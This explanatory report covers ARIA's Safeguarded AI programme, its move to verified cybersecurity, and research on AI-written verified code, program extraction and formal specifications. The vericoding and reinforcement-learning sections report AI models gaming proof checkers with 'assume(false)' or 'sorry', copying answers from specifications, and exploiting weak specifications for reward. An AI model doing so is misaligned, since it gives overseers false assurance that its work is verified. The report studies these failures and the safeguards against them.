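Dalrymple set out to refute three sceptical claims, each with its own demonstration:

1. Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. ARIA would build tools with which experts who are not mathematicians could write models and specifications of their own systems.
2. Even if they could, it would not be competitive to train an AI that provably meets such a specification. ARIA would fund a controller for a complex system, tested in simulation, with proved limits on its risk. It would have to perform better than controllers without a proof and also cope better with adverse events.
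3. Even if such AI existed, nobody would use it, because businesses would simply adopt ordinary AI. ARIA would help an organisation to run a verified system in its actual operations.

The criteria for choosing applications avoided many of the problems that Dickson later raised. The science had to be well understood, the necessary measurements had to be feasible, and the predictions could not be too sensitive to small errors in the starting data. A good application also had versions of many sizes, from almost trivial to beyond current methods, so that researchers could measure their progress.

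Besides improving the grid, Dalrymple hoped to persuade rival countries and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. In a simplified game-theoretic model, their willingness to agree depends on how many years of research it would take before such systems could protect humanity from rogue AIs, and what share of the profits from unconstrained AI they would earn in the meantime. Dalrymple estimated that people generally expected 30 years and 3%, at which rivals would not want to cooperate. A successful programme might change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, which would make cooperation rational in the model. These numbers are guesses, but they show that the plan relied heavily on persuading people that there was still time.

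### Drug supplies and invoices

Nine teams took part in the first phase of the applications work, according to the University of Oxford (2025). Their job was to find out what users needed and to draft models and specifications by hand before the programme's own tools were ready, so nobody expected them to deliver a finished gatekeeper.

One of the teams, SAILS, works on the supply of medicines. Its leaders, Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, run the start-up HASH. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the team's interviews with more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, its library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and its search for the most promising applications. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems. ARIA does not mention any completed proof or deployment.

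For example, someone could use such a model to prove that a hospital will never run out of a drug. The hospital uses at most 40 doses a day, and every order it places in the evening arrives by the seventh morning after that. It starts with 280 doses, and each evening it orders enough to bring its stock plus outstanding orders back up to 280. All 280 of those doses have arrived by the seventh morning, and the hospital uses at most 7 × 40 = 280 doses between that evening and the end of the seventh day, so it never runs out.

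If a closed port stretches delivery to ten days, the hospital can be up to 120 doses short. The proof is easy, but it is hard to know whether deliveries take at most seven days. Interviews are a sensible way to learn about closed ports, spoiled batches and late paperwork. But even 80 experts may all leave out a disruption that none of them has experienced, and a proof based on their answers would leave it out too.

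Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker at the University of Oxford lead a project on AI that analyses or automates business processes. They planned to describe these processes as probabilistic models and analyse them with PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a model.

Suppose 2% of a company's invoices are fraudulent. An AI pays 5% of the fraudulent ones immediately and sends the rest to a clerk, who misses 10% of those. The fraudulent invoices that the company pays then make up 0.02 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.29% of all invoices. If the clerk may miss up to 30% when busy, and nobody knows how often the clerk is that busy, the worst case is 0.67%. A company with a limit of 0.5% would have to improve the AI or hire another clerk. PRISM can do such calculations for processes with far more steps, though someone still has to measure the error rates.

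The April 2025 Oxford announcement describes what the team planned to do, so it is not yet evidence that the approach works on a real company's processes. The project shows that the workflow can apply to an office as well as a machine. In both cases the model must include figures about people, such as how closely a tired clerk reads.

### The machine-learning award

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a single organisation to develop the AI methods in the workflow. It required the organisation to be a non-profit with excellent security and did not allow universities to host the work directly. Dalrymple said the caution was due to the risk that the results could also make AI much easier to misuse, since a method for making AI meet any specification works for harmful ones too. An archived call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to write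 full proposals.

In November 2025, shortly before the deadline for those proposals, ARIA cancelled the award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, and that many of the abilities the award was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon without ARIA's money. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could stop at once, Dalrymple quickly agreed.

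The forecast has held up well for writing proofs. General-purpose models now write proofs far larger than those for control certificates. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean about the compiled encryption code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents proved that the code matches its specification, and flagged 1% of it for people to review.

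But the award was also meant to produce controllers trained to be easy to verify, and reliable estimates of risk in models of the physical world. Proofs about encryption code provide little evidence about either. Specialised training can still help with certificates too, as it did for the small language model that Fu and colleagues fine-tuned. ARIA may have been right that general-purpose models would catch up, but nobody will find out what the specialised team would have added.

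### An assumption about access to dangerous AI

ARIA then cancelled the second phase of the physical applications, in which teams would have built on the first nine projects. It let the existing projects run to their planned end and considered extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the reason was that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can do both useful and dangerous work, such as finding security flaws for defenders or for attackers. The applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chat service.

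The reasoning seems to be that if companies had kept their most dangerous models off the market, a gatekeeper could have been the way for a grid operator to benefit from one, and a successful demonstration might have influenced who got access. But once anyone can use such a model through an ordinary chat service, a gatekeeper around the grid operator's copy doesn't stop an attacker who uses another copy.

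Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. The plan moves the £18 million to the programme's software tools. Ammann says the change was also made because a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers would target.

Attackers can already use AI to find flaws that people overlooked for decades. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), includes among its examples a 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but Ammann (2026) argues in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that the models help both sides about equally, while only defenders have to get fixes installed on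 old systems that can't easily be switched off. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, and a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, had already shown that verified software could withstand expert attackers.

Software is also easier to model than a power grid. ARIA limits the work to attacks that consist of sending data to a program, which excludes attacks that deceive employees, exploit misconfigured systems or measure a chip's power consumption. The world model therefore has to describe code and hardware, but not weather or people. This still takes work, because chip makers usually describe what their instructions do in hundreds of pages of prose, some of it ambiguous. ARIA estimates that the attacks it wants to prevent account for only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

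### What the changes leave open

ARIA never tested the second and third sceptical claims. It cancelled the machine-learning award before anyone could train the verified controller, and it cancelled the second application phase before anyone could use one. The assumption that ARIA calls falsified was about who would have access to dangerous AI. Whether a grid battery's controller meets its specification does not depend on what chat services offer to the public.

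The argument for getting rivals to cooperate has weakened much more. It depended on years of restraint while systems with formal guarantees earned a growing share of AI's profits, and both ARIA's comment on open availability and Ammann's on international agreement suggest that this restraint will not happen. Verified controllers might still be worth having for a grid or a hospital, but they would be ordinary safety engineering, with far less influence on how people use AI elsewhere.

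The move to cybersecurity also postpones the hardest part of the dispute over world models. Dickson accepts that proofs about software can succeed, so verifying software would not resolve the objection about rough models of the physical world. Ammann still wants to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and is considering another call for applications in 2027. The programme ends that December, so a new team would have little time to get a controller into service.

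Tooling is the part of the original plan that has grown. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, including work by Abate, Capucci and Myers, to define common languages for world models, specifications and certificates. At least seven of them had closed by September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, gives a planned budget of £14.2 million for the software platform and its user interfaces, before the extra £18 million.

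Ammann describes a database in which many AI agents can work on the same models and proofs at once, and which can reject a change that comes without a valid proof. Suppose the warehouse engineers learn that their robot's brakes slow it at only 0.8 m/s² instead of 1. They would enter the new figure, and the database would recheck only the proofs that used the old one. This could save a lot of work in keeping a guarantee up to date, but someone still has to notice that the brakes are worse than the figure in the model.

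ARIA is also funding Metron, a set of tests that Galois, a company specialising in formal methods, is developing with the Kestrel Institute and the company Kry10. Metron is meant to show where AI models fail when they reason formally about code, and whether better tools could prevent those failures.

### Eight projects and a red team

The May 2026 call offered £20 million for three to six teams and one red team, a group that tries to break into the systems the others build. ARIA has since announced eight projects, with funding totalling £22 million. They cover production-grade software and hardware, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

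ARIA planned the work in eight-week cycles. For six weeks, a team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification under stated assumptions about the attacker. The red team then attacks it for a week and reports what it tried, with instructions for reproducing any successful attack. In the last week, the builders study the report and agree on their next target with ARIA, which can raise the difficulty as AI models improve.

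A typical team has two to four people and may spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. The schedule runs for 65 weeks, until the end of November 2027, which is enough for about seven cycles, allowing for breaks. Computing could therefore cost up to £1.4 million per team, or half of an average award. AI has to be central to the work, and ARIA asked for projects that would not be feasible without it.

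One example target in the call shows what a specification might look like. It involves WireGuard, a widely used protocol for encrypted internet connections. A company can use WireGuard to link its devices into a private network, in which a control program tells each device which others it may contact and gives it the keys it needs. The specification would require that each device can learn about and reach only the devices that the company's access policy allows. This must stay true whenever someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws access, so the proof would use induction, as the proof for the pump did.

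A device may keep its access after permission is withdrawn. Suppose a water company lets a contractor's laptop connect to a pumping station, then withdraws permission while the station is offline. The station still has the laptop's old key, so the laptop may get in if it reaches the station before the control program does. The specification has to state whether this counts as a violation, or how soon the old key must stop working. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption is sound and that the company has identified each device correctly.

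The red team's job is to attack such assumptions. It can watch the teams' work during the six weeks of building, so it starts with some knowledge of the systems. If it gets in, the report can show whether the specification left something out, the description of the attacker was unrealistic, or some unverified part of the system failed. If it doesn't get in, that is only modest evidence of security, because criminals may have months to attack and the red team has one week. ARIA planned for the red team to work with three to five teams at a time, on a total budget of £2–3 million. With eight projects, it may have to put less effort into each.

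Winning teams may keep the rights to their software but must publish their specifications and proofs. ARIA also judges whether anyone is likely to adopt the result. If a team has done nothing to sell or deploy its system within 12 months of the project ending, ARIA can require it to release the software openly or can transfer the commercial rights to someone else.

ARIA has not yet reported results from the eight projects. If they began on 1 September as planned, the red team made its first attacks in mid-October, and the second round is due in mid-December.

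## Verified programs written from specifications or extracted from networks

ARIA's cybersecurity projects depend on general-purpose models writing programs and proofs far faster than people can. A model can start from a formal specification and write a program that meets it. Or people can train a neural network to do a task, extract the method it learned as ordinary code, and verify that code. Writing from specifications has improved quickly since 2024, while extraction has so far worked only for small tasks.

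### A loop and its proof

Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants a program that works out how many full doses a vial holds. The vial contains a units of a drug and each dose takes b units, both whole numbers. The program returns the number of doses, q, and the amount left over, r. Its specification has two parts:

- The precondition is what must be true before the program runs: a ≥ 0 and b > 0.
- The postcondition is what the program must ensure when it finishes: a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b.

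A language model might write this program:

1. Set q = 0 and r = a.
2. While r ≥ b, subtract b from r and add 1 to q.
3. Return q and r.

With 17 units and doses of 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, and the program returns 3 doses with 2 units left over.

A proof has to cover every a and b, however often the loop runs. It therefore needs an invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0, and the proof consists of four checks:

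- At the start, q = 0 and r = a, so the invariant holds.
- If the invariant holds before a pass, it holds afterwards. The new values give (q + 1)·b + (r − b) = q·b + r = a, and r − b is not negative because the loop runs only while r ≥ b.
- When the loop stops, r < b. Together with the invariant, this is the postcondition.
- The loop does stop, because each pass lowers r by at least 1 and r never falls below 0. This check needs b > 0, since with b = 0 the loop would run forever.

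In Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, the model writes the program and the invariant, and an automatic solver checks them. If the model omits r ≥ 0 from the invariant, Dafny reports that it cannot establish 0 ≤ r at the end. The model uses the error message to add the missing condition and tries again. In Lean, the model must also write the proof steps, though tactics can fill in many of them.

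The specification sets no limit on running time. With a = 10^18 and b = 1, this verified program would take more than 30 years at a billion passes per second. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, likewise found that programs that pass verification do not necessarily do well in run-time tests.

### Twelve thousand specifications

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications for this kind of task. Of these, 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, which adds verification to the programming language Rust. The specifications come from older verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software, and language models translated many of them from one language to another. After checks for compilation, formatting and quality, 10,868 remained for the experiments.

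Nine general-purpose models, with no special training for the task, received files containing a specification and blanks for the code and proof. A script inserted each model's answers into the original file and ran the checker. If the check failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten for a difficult set about arithmetic with very large numbers.

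A model can get a file past a checker without solving the task. In Verus it can write "assume(false)", which makes the checker accept a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. In Lean it can write the placeholder "sorry" instead of a proof. The script rejected answers that contained such tricks, and models could fill in only the blanks, so they could not weaken the postcondition. Bursuc and colleagues also anticipated that a model might open a comment in one blank and close it in a later one, so that the checker would ignore the specification in between, but no model did this.

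It is harder to stop a model from copying the answer out of the specification. If the specification defines a function that divides a by b and requires q to equal the function's result, the program can call that function. In Dafny and Verus, specification writers can partly prevent this by marking such functions as "ghost", so that they exist only for the proof and cannot run.

Bursuc and colleagues report success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, but these figures count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single models did considerably worse:

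| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The Lean figures leave out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which at least one model solved 42%.

Part of the gap comes from the languages themselves, but the rates do not measure how much harder one language is than another. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, while Verus uses Rust's fixed-size integers, so a Verus proof about the dose program would also have to show that q never grows too large to store. It never does, because q never exceeds a, but the model has to prove this. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that Lean's rate is low mostly because models had been trained to use Lean more for mathematics than for code.

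The tasks also differ between languages. About a quarter of the Lean tasks relied on a new feature of the language, and the models together solved only 7.6% of those. Without those tasks, Lean's rate would have been about 33%. On the 172 tasks that exist in all three languages, the pooled rates were 96%, 78% and 44%, in the same order as before. But on the 62 tasks about very large numbers, the models did better in Lean (13%) than in Verus (5%).

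Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful answers and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poorly translated ones. In roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had correctly solved a different problem from the intended one.

DafnyBench, an older set of 782 Dafny programs, is easier because it supplies the program and its specification, and the model adds only hints such as invariants. In June 2024 the best result was 68%, by Claude 3 Opus. A little over a year later, Bursuc and colleagues reported 96%, but this again pools results from several models. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%, a gain of 21 percentage points over Claude 3 Opus. In June 2026, Breen and colleagues verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%) with a system that repeatedly repairs failed attempts.

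### How quickly the benchmarks filled up

The low rates in Lean were partly due to how researchers ran the models. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, repeated 423 of the Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark, choosing sets with relatively reliable specifications. In nearly the original setup, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, hardly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved in 2025. Yao then switched reasoning on, let the model see its earlier attempts, and gave it a tool to search Lean's mathematical library. GPT-5.4 then solved 60.3% with ten calls per task and 95.0% with 50. Yao made these changes together, so it is unclear how much each helped.

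A model can also choose a program that is easy to verify. *P³* (2026) describes a method that plans the program and the proof together. On VERINA, a set of 189 short Lean tasks, it raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 59.3%, with only the specification and Lean tools, to 72.0%. *WybeCoder* (2026) covers programs with loops and changing variables, like most ordinary software. A language model judges whether each answer is written this way, to discourage copying from the specification. The system verified heapsort, a standard but intricate sorting method.

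*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results so far. Its system, EasyProver, runs Anthropic's Fable 5 without further training. An agent can delegate parts of a proof to other agents, which can delegate further, and the hardest proofs involved more than 300 agents. Each agent works separately and returns only its result, so its failed attempts stay out of the delegating agent's context. The Comparator tool checks the finished file.

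EasyProver settled all 189 VERINA tasks, all 77 AlgoVeri tasks, and 597 of 600 proof tasks in NTP4VC, a benchmark with material from industrial verification. These figures are not directly comparable with Yao's 95%, because EasyProver only had to find proofs, while the model in Yao's experiment also had to write the programs. EasyProver's totals also include refutations. On NTP4VC, it proved 588 statements true and 9 false.

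Refutations are useful because they expose errors in a benchmark. According to Ganguly and colleagues, a system from the company Harmonic settled 183 VERINA tasks in 2025 and proved 160 of them, so the other 23 statements must have been false. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited VERINA and another Lean benchmark, CLEVER, and their maintainers have since fixed some of the bugs. A score near 100% on a benchmark with false statements would be suspicious if it counted only proofs.

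Ganguly and colleagues built a harder benchmark, AEGIS, because the existing ones had become too easy. A language model wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, and a tool called Aeneas translated them into Lean. The team kept 2,045 programs that passed the tests in Rust and gave the same outputs in Lean. Another agent wrote statements about these programs before EasyProver was run on them. In a sample of 2,000 statements, EasyProver proved 1,054, or 52.7%, with a limit of 30 minutes per statement.

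EasyProver proved 84% of the statements about edge cases but only 31% of explicit contracts, which spell out conditions on a program's inputs and outputs. The translated code makes proofs longer because every addition might overflow, every list access might be out of range, and each loop becomes several generated functions. Some of the 943 statements EasyProver left unsettled may be false, so its 52.7% success rate could understate the share of true statements it can prove.

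Automatic checking also lets models be trained on these tasks, with a reward for every verified program. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models this way in Dafny and raised the success rate from 2.2% to 58.1%. But the models had partly learned to exploit weak specifications. If the dose program's postcondition left out r < b, for example, a model could return q = 0 and r = a and collect the reward without dividing anything. After Tan removed weak tasks and let the model revise its answers, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, a more believable gain.

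### From one function to a whole system

Most tasks in the vericoding benchmark require a single function and have solutions of under 100 lines. An operating-system kernel such as seL4 has thousands of lines, and its functions depend on each other. Every caller of a function must be proved to meet that function's precondition. For example, if a nurse types the dose size into a form, the code that reads the form has to reject zero before it calls the dose program. If the dose program guaranteed only a = q·b + r, its own proof would still pass, but a caller that needed the remainder to be smaller than a dose could not be proved correct.

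In the benchmarks, each function comes with a specification. The owner of a whole system may care only about one overall property, such as "no patient's record reaches another hospital", so the engineers or the model must write suitable specifications for hundreds of internal functions. A bad specification can force them to redo many proofs.

High success rates on small tasks can also be misleading. A model with an independent 95% chance of succeeding on each of 50 functions has only an 8% chance of completing them all. But the checker shows which functions failed, typically two or three, so an engineer can concentrate on those, whereas in ordinary AI-written code the faulty functions look like all the others.

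Researchers have started to test models on larger software. *P³* introduces Lean4Commit0, whose tasks come from software libraries and include specifications that relate several functions to one another. Tan built Dalek-Bench from a project to verify a cryptography library used by Signal, and describes the first results as weak. Agents have since verified Signal's compiled encryption code, which suggests that the weak results reflect Tan's setup more than the limits of current models. *VeriBench* has 452 tasks that start from ordinary Python code, and it also requires the model to write the specification, which the other benchmarks usually supply.

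### The argument for discarding the network

Programmers can write a program that calculates doses from a specification, but nobody has managed to write a good translation program that way. Neural networks instead learned to translate by training on examples. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that people could use networks to learn such skills without having to run the networks afterwards.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose to train a neural network, convert what it has learned into code, prove that the code meets a specification written by people with AI help, and deploy only the code. They start with a network because a small change to its parameters changes its output slightly, so training can calculate which changes would help and improve the network step by step. A search through possible Python programs has no such guidance, because changing one symbol may break the program. Once training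 is over, they argue, ordinary parallel code could carry out the network's fixed computation as efficiently as the network does.

They see two ways to get the code. A language model could write it directly, much as a physicist can write down how objects fall. But humans are the only species that can explain their own skills fairly well, so a model might need human-level intelligence to turn all of its knowledge into code, and by then it might be too late to ensure safety. Alternatively, a second AI could examine the trained network's weights and activity to work out the method it uses. This approach is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

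Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only a proof is enough. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI might find it. The logic is correct, but it puts no limit on the length of the proof. A device with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 states. The shortest proof might amount to going through them all, so a system can be safe even though nobody will ever be able to prove it.

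The claim about efficiency has a similar gap, because Tegmark and Omohundro do not show that skills like translation can be written as programs that are easier to verify than the network. A programmer can turn any network into code by writing out its additions and multiplications, but that code is no easier to verify. The plan needs a program whose structure a proof can use. A short one exists for addition, but translation has idioms and exceptions, so a program for it might be as long and irregular as the network. Without an argument that better programs exist for such skills, the case for extraction rests on experiments.

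### Decision trees that play Pong

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama had already turned neural controllers into decision trees. A decision tree maps a situation to an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball is more than 3 units to the left. A tree with 31 nodes has 15 tests and 16 possible outcomes, so a verifier has few cases to consider at each step, compared with the 2^300 on-off combinations of an ACAS Xu network.

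Their method, VIPER, begins with a trained network and works in rounds:

1. Let the current tree play (in the first round, the network plays) and record the situations that arise.
2. Note which action the network would have taken in each situation, and add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
3. Sample from the examples, with more weight on situations where a mistake would be costly, and train a new tree on the sample.

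VIPER weights each situation s by V(s) − min Q(s, a), the network's expected future score minus the expected score after the worst possible action. If the worst move loses 0.1 points in one situation and 10 points in another, the second counts a hundred times as much. More of the tree's questions can then go to situations where a bad move loses more points. At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree. For the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an earlier method without this weighting needed 7,967.

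Bastani and colleagues also made a simpler version of Pong, in which one paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. To prove that the paddle never misses, it is enough to show that every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, because the argument then repeats. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests, but the solver Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network handled that case correctly, so extraction had introduced the error. After examining the counterexample, Bastani and colleagues added a question to the tree, and Z3 then proved that the paddle never misses. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

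A tree with three nodes was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart, another standard problem. Z3 proved that the pole stays up, but only for ten time steps and in a simplified, linear model of the motion with no proved error bound.

### Reading an adder out of a network

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to recover the method inside a network, whereas VIPER only imitates the network's behaviour. They used small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their program, MIPS, searches for the smallest network that does a task with 100% accuracy and simplifies its weights. It then looks for whole numbers or bits that the hidden states represent. For example, if a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, and the values stand for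 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS uses these whole numbers or bits to describe the network as a table, then searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and writes them out as Python.

In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS identified as the four combinations of two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. The resulting program uses the method children learn at school. To add 3 and 1, or 11 and 01 in binary, it starts with the rightmost digits, where 1 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 1 + 0 plus the carry gives 0 and carries 1 again. The last carry becomes the leading digit, so the answer is 100, which is 4.

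Michaud and colleagues translated this program into Dafny by hand, added invariants, and proved it correct for ten-bit numbers. A computer could have tested all of the roughly one million pairs of such numbers. The example matters more as a demonstration, because the same reasoning about the carry would work for numbers of any length.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to guess the rule from examples, solved 30. It is far behind current models, so this comparison is mainly of historical interest. Some of the extracted programs were strange. The one for a running total is correct, but a reader has to work out why, because it starts at 884, subtracts each number, and returns 884 minus the result.

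### Which skills have resisted extraction

The networks had learned all 62 of Michaud and colleagues' tasks perfectly, so all 30 failures occurred when MIPS tried to extract programs from them. MIPS could not recover how networks check whether brackets match or find the largest number so far, although people can program both in a few lines. In some cases, noise put a few wrong entries into the table, so no simple formula fitted it. In others, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network stored information as continuous values, which MIPS cannot turn into whole numbers or bits. Michaud and colleagues think better training and support for continuous values could fix many of these failures.

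Movement is harder. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes to run the "half-cheetah", a simulated two-legged robot. It scored 4% less than the network, and they did not prove anything about it. Later work on trees has had other goals. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents that act at once. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's trees grow too large for people to follow, and that several rival methods worked only on toy problems made for them. Readability matters when people have to repair a tree, as Bastani and colleagues did with the Pong paddle, although a solver doesn't require it.

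These methods have had little success with vision either. The network used to train the Pong tree took the screen image as input, but the tree takes the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers. Another program has to extract those numbers from the image, and any proof about the tree assumes that they are right. Extracting them is easy in Pong, because the ball is a few bright pixels, but on a street, recognising a pedestrian is most of the problem.

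Neither method has produced a program that comes close to matching the skills people value most in large networks, such as translating or holding a conversation. Tegmark and Omohundro cite these as tasks where learned methods beat anything people can program. Even if someone extracted a translator as tidy code, a verifier could not check it without a formal definition of a good translation.

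## Turning what people want into a formal specification

Nobody has a formal definition of a good translation, and a first attempt to specify even a well-understood task, such as sorting a list of numbers, can easily go wrong. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, consider the requirement that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no items out of order. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input rules that program out. But if this only means that the same numbers appear in both lists, a program may still turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. The specification has to require that every number appears as often in the output as in the input.

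### Too weak, too strong or vacuous

A specification is too weak if a program can meet it and still do the wrong thing, as the empty list shows. It is too strong if it rules out a program that people would be happy with. Suppose a clinic wants its patients listed by age and doesn't care about the order of patients of the same age. A specification that also demands alphabetical order among them rejects good programs. If it instead demands that each patient be older than the one before, and two patients are 40, no program can meet it.

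A vacuous specification never applies, so every program meets it. An example is "if the list has more than ten items and fewer than five, the output is in order". A specification can also be too weak and too strong at once. One in Amster and colleagues' benchmark should describe removing the first item of a list, but a wrong index makes it describe removing the last, so it accepts a wrong program and rejects the right one.

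As with the idle pump, a correct proof does not reveal such faults. The search for a proof fails if no program can meet the specification, but it can also fail because a proof is hard to find. Amster and colleagues' benchmark has 182 Dafny specifications that don't match their English requirements, and the programs pass verification in every case.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) points out that whether a specification does more harm by being too strong or too weak depends on how it is used. The pump's hourly limit is a requirement to enforce, so a limit of 9 mL instead of 10 is inconvenient but cannot cause an overdose. The proof relies on the sensor's accuracy, so the specification should assume no more accuracy than the real sensor delivers.

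(The literature also calls specifications "sound" and "complete", but in opposite senses. For Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, a sound specification accepts only correct programs. For Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, a sound one rejects no correct program.)

### From a few tests to a full specification

Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, starts from a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user may want to keep one 2 and get [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop both and get [1, 3, 4]. A language model typically writes the first program without asking. Lahiri proposes that models should first translate such requests into specifications that a machine can check, and distinguishes four kinds:

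- Tests give the expected output for particular inputs.
- Code contracts are conditions that the program checks whenever it runs, for example that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input.
- Logical contracts, in languages such as Dafny or Verus, are conditions that a verifier proves for all inputs.
- Domain-specific languages describe a task so completely that a tool can generate correct code from the description.

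A single test can settle what "remove duplicates" means, and anyone can read it. Other kinds of specification take more work but cover more. Language models have written contracts that caught one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection from large Java projects. At the far end of the range, a system called 3DGen translated the prose of internet standards into a language for message formats and has produced verified code for reading 20 formats.

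### Judging a specification without a correct one

Engineers can test code against a specification, but they can test a specification only against what the user has in mind. Examples are the cheapest sample of that. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), an earlier paper by Lahiri, uses them in two ways. A good specification should accept the correct output for each example and reject the output after someone has altered it. Here is how three specifications of sorting do on the input [2, 1, 2]:

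| Output | In order | In order, same numbers | In order, each number as often as in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 2] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1, 2] | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2, 1, 2] | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The method exposed an error in a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". GPT-4 had written the specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, but it did not require every shared element to appear in the result, so once again a program could satisfy it by returning an empty list.

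The result depends on which wrong outputs the engineers try. Without [1, 2] in the table, the second specification would look perfect. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets its wrong outputs by making small changes to a correct program, such as swapping one operator for another, and keeping the outputs that differ from the correct program's. This imitates programming slips better than misunderstandings of the task.

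Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, works without examples. One language model translates the specification into plain English, and a second compares the translation with the original requirement. The first model isn't shown the requirement, because it might then describe what the program should do instead of what the specification requires. The tool caught 94.5% of the mismatches in Dafny and 88.4% in Lean, but it also wrongly flagged between 8% and 22% of the correct specifications, depending on the language. When the judging model was the strongest one tested, the translation step was almost no better than a well-worded direct question. Most of the mismatches came from mechanical edits, such as negating a statement or changing a number, so the tool may do worse on a requirement that everyone forgot.

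In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett also translate the formula back into English, but then formalise that English and have a solver check whether the two formulas are equivalent. They applied this to Texas laws on transport and on parks and wildlife. Equivalent formulas can still both misstate the law. If the first formula leaves out an exception, an accurate English description of it will too, and the second formula will match the first.

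People can also specify what they want by choosing between candidate programs. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri describes, generates several programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about those. For sorting, it might ask whether [2, 1, 2] should become [1, 2]. A "no" eliminates every candidate that drops repeated numbers, and the user never has to read a formula. In a small study on benchmark problems, the share of AI-written programs that 15 professional developers judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. The method can't expose a mistake that all the candidates share, because it only asks about inputs on which they disagree.

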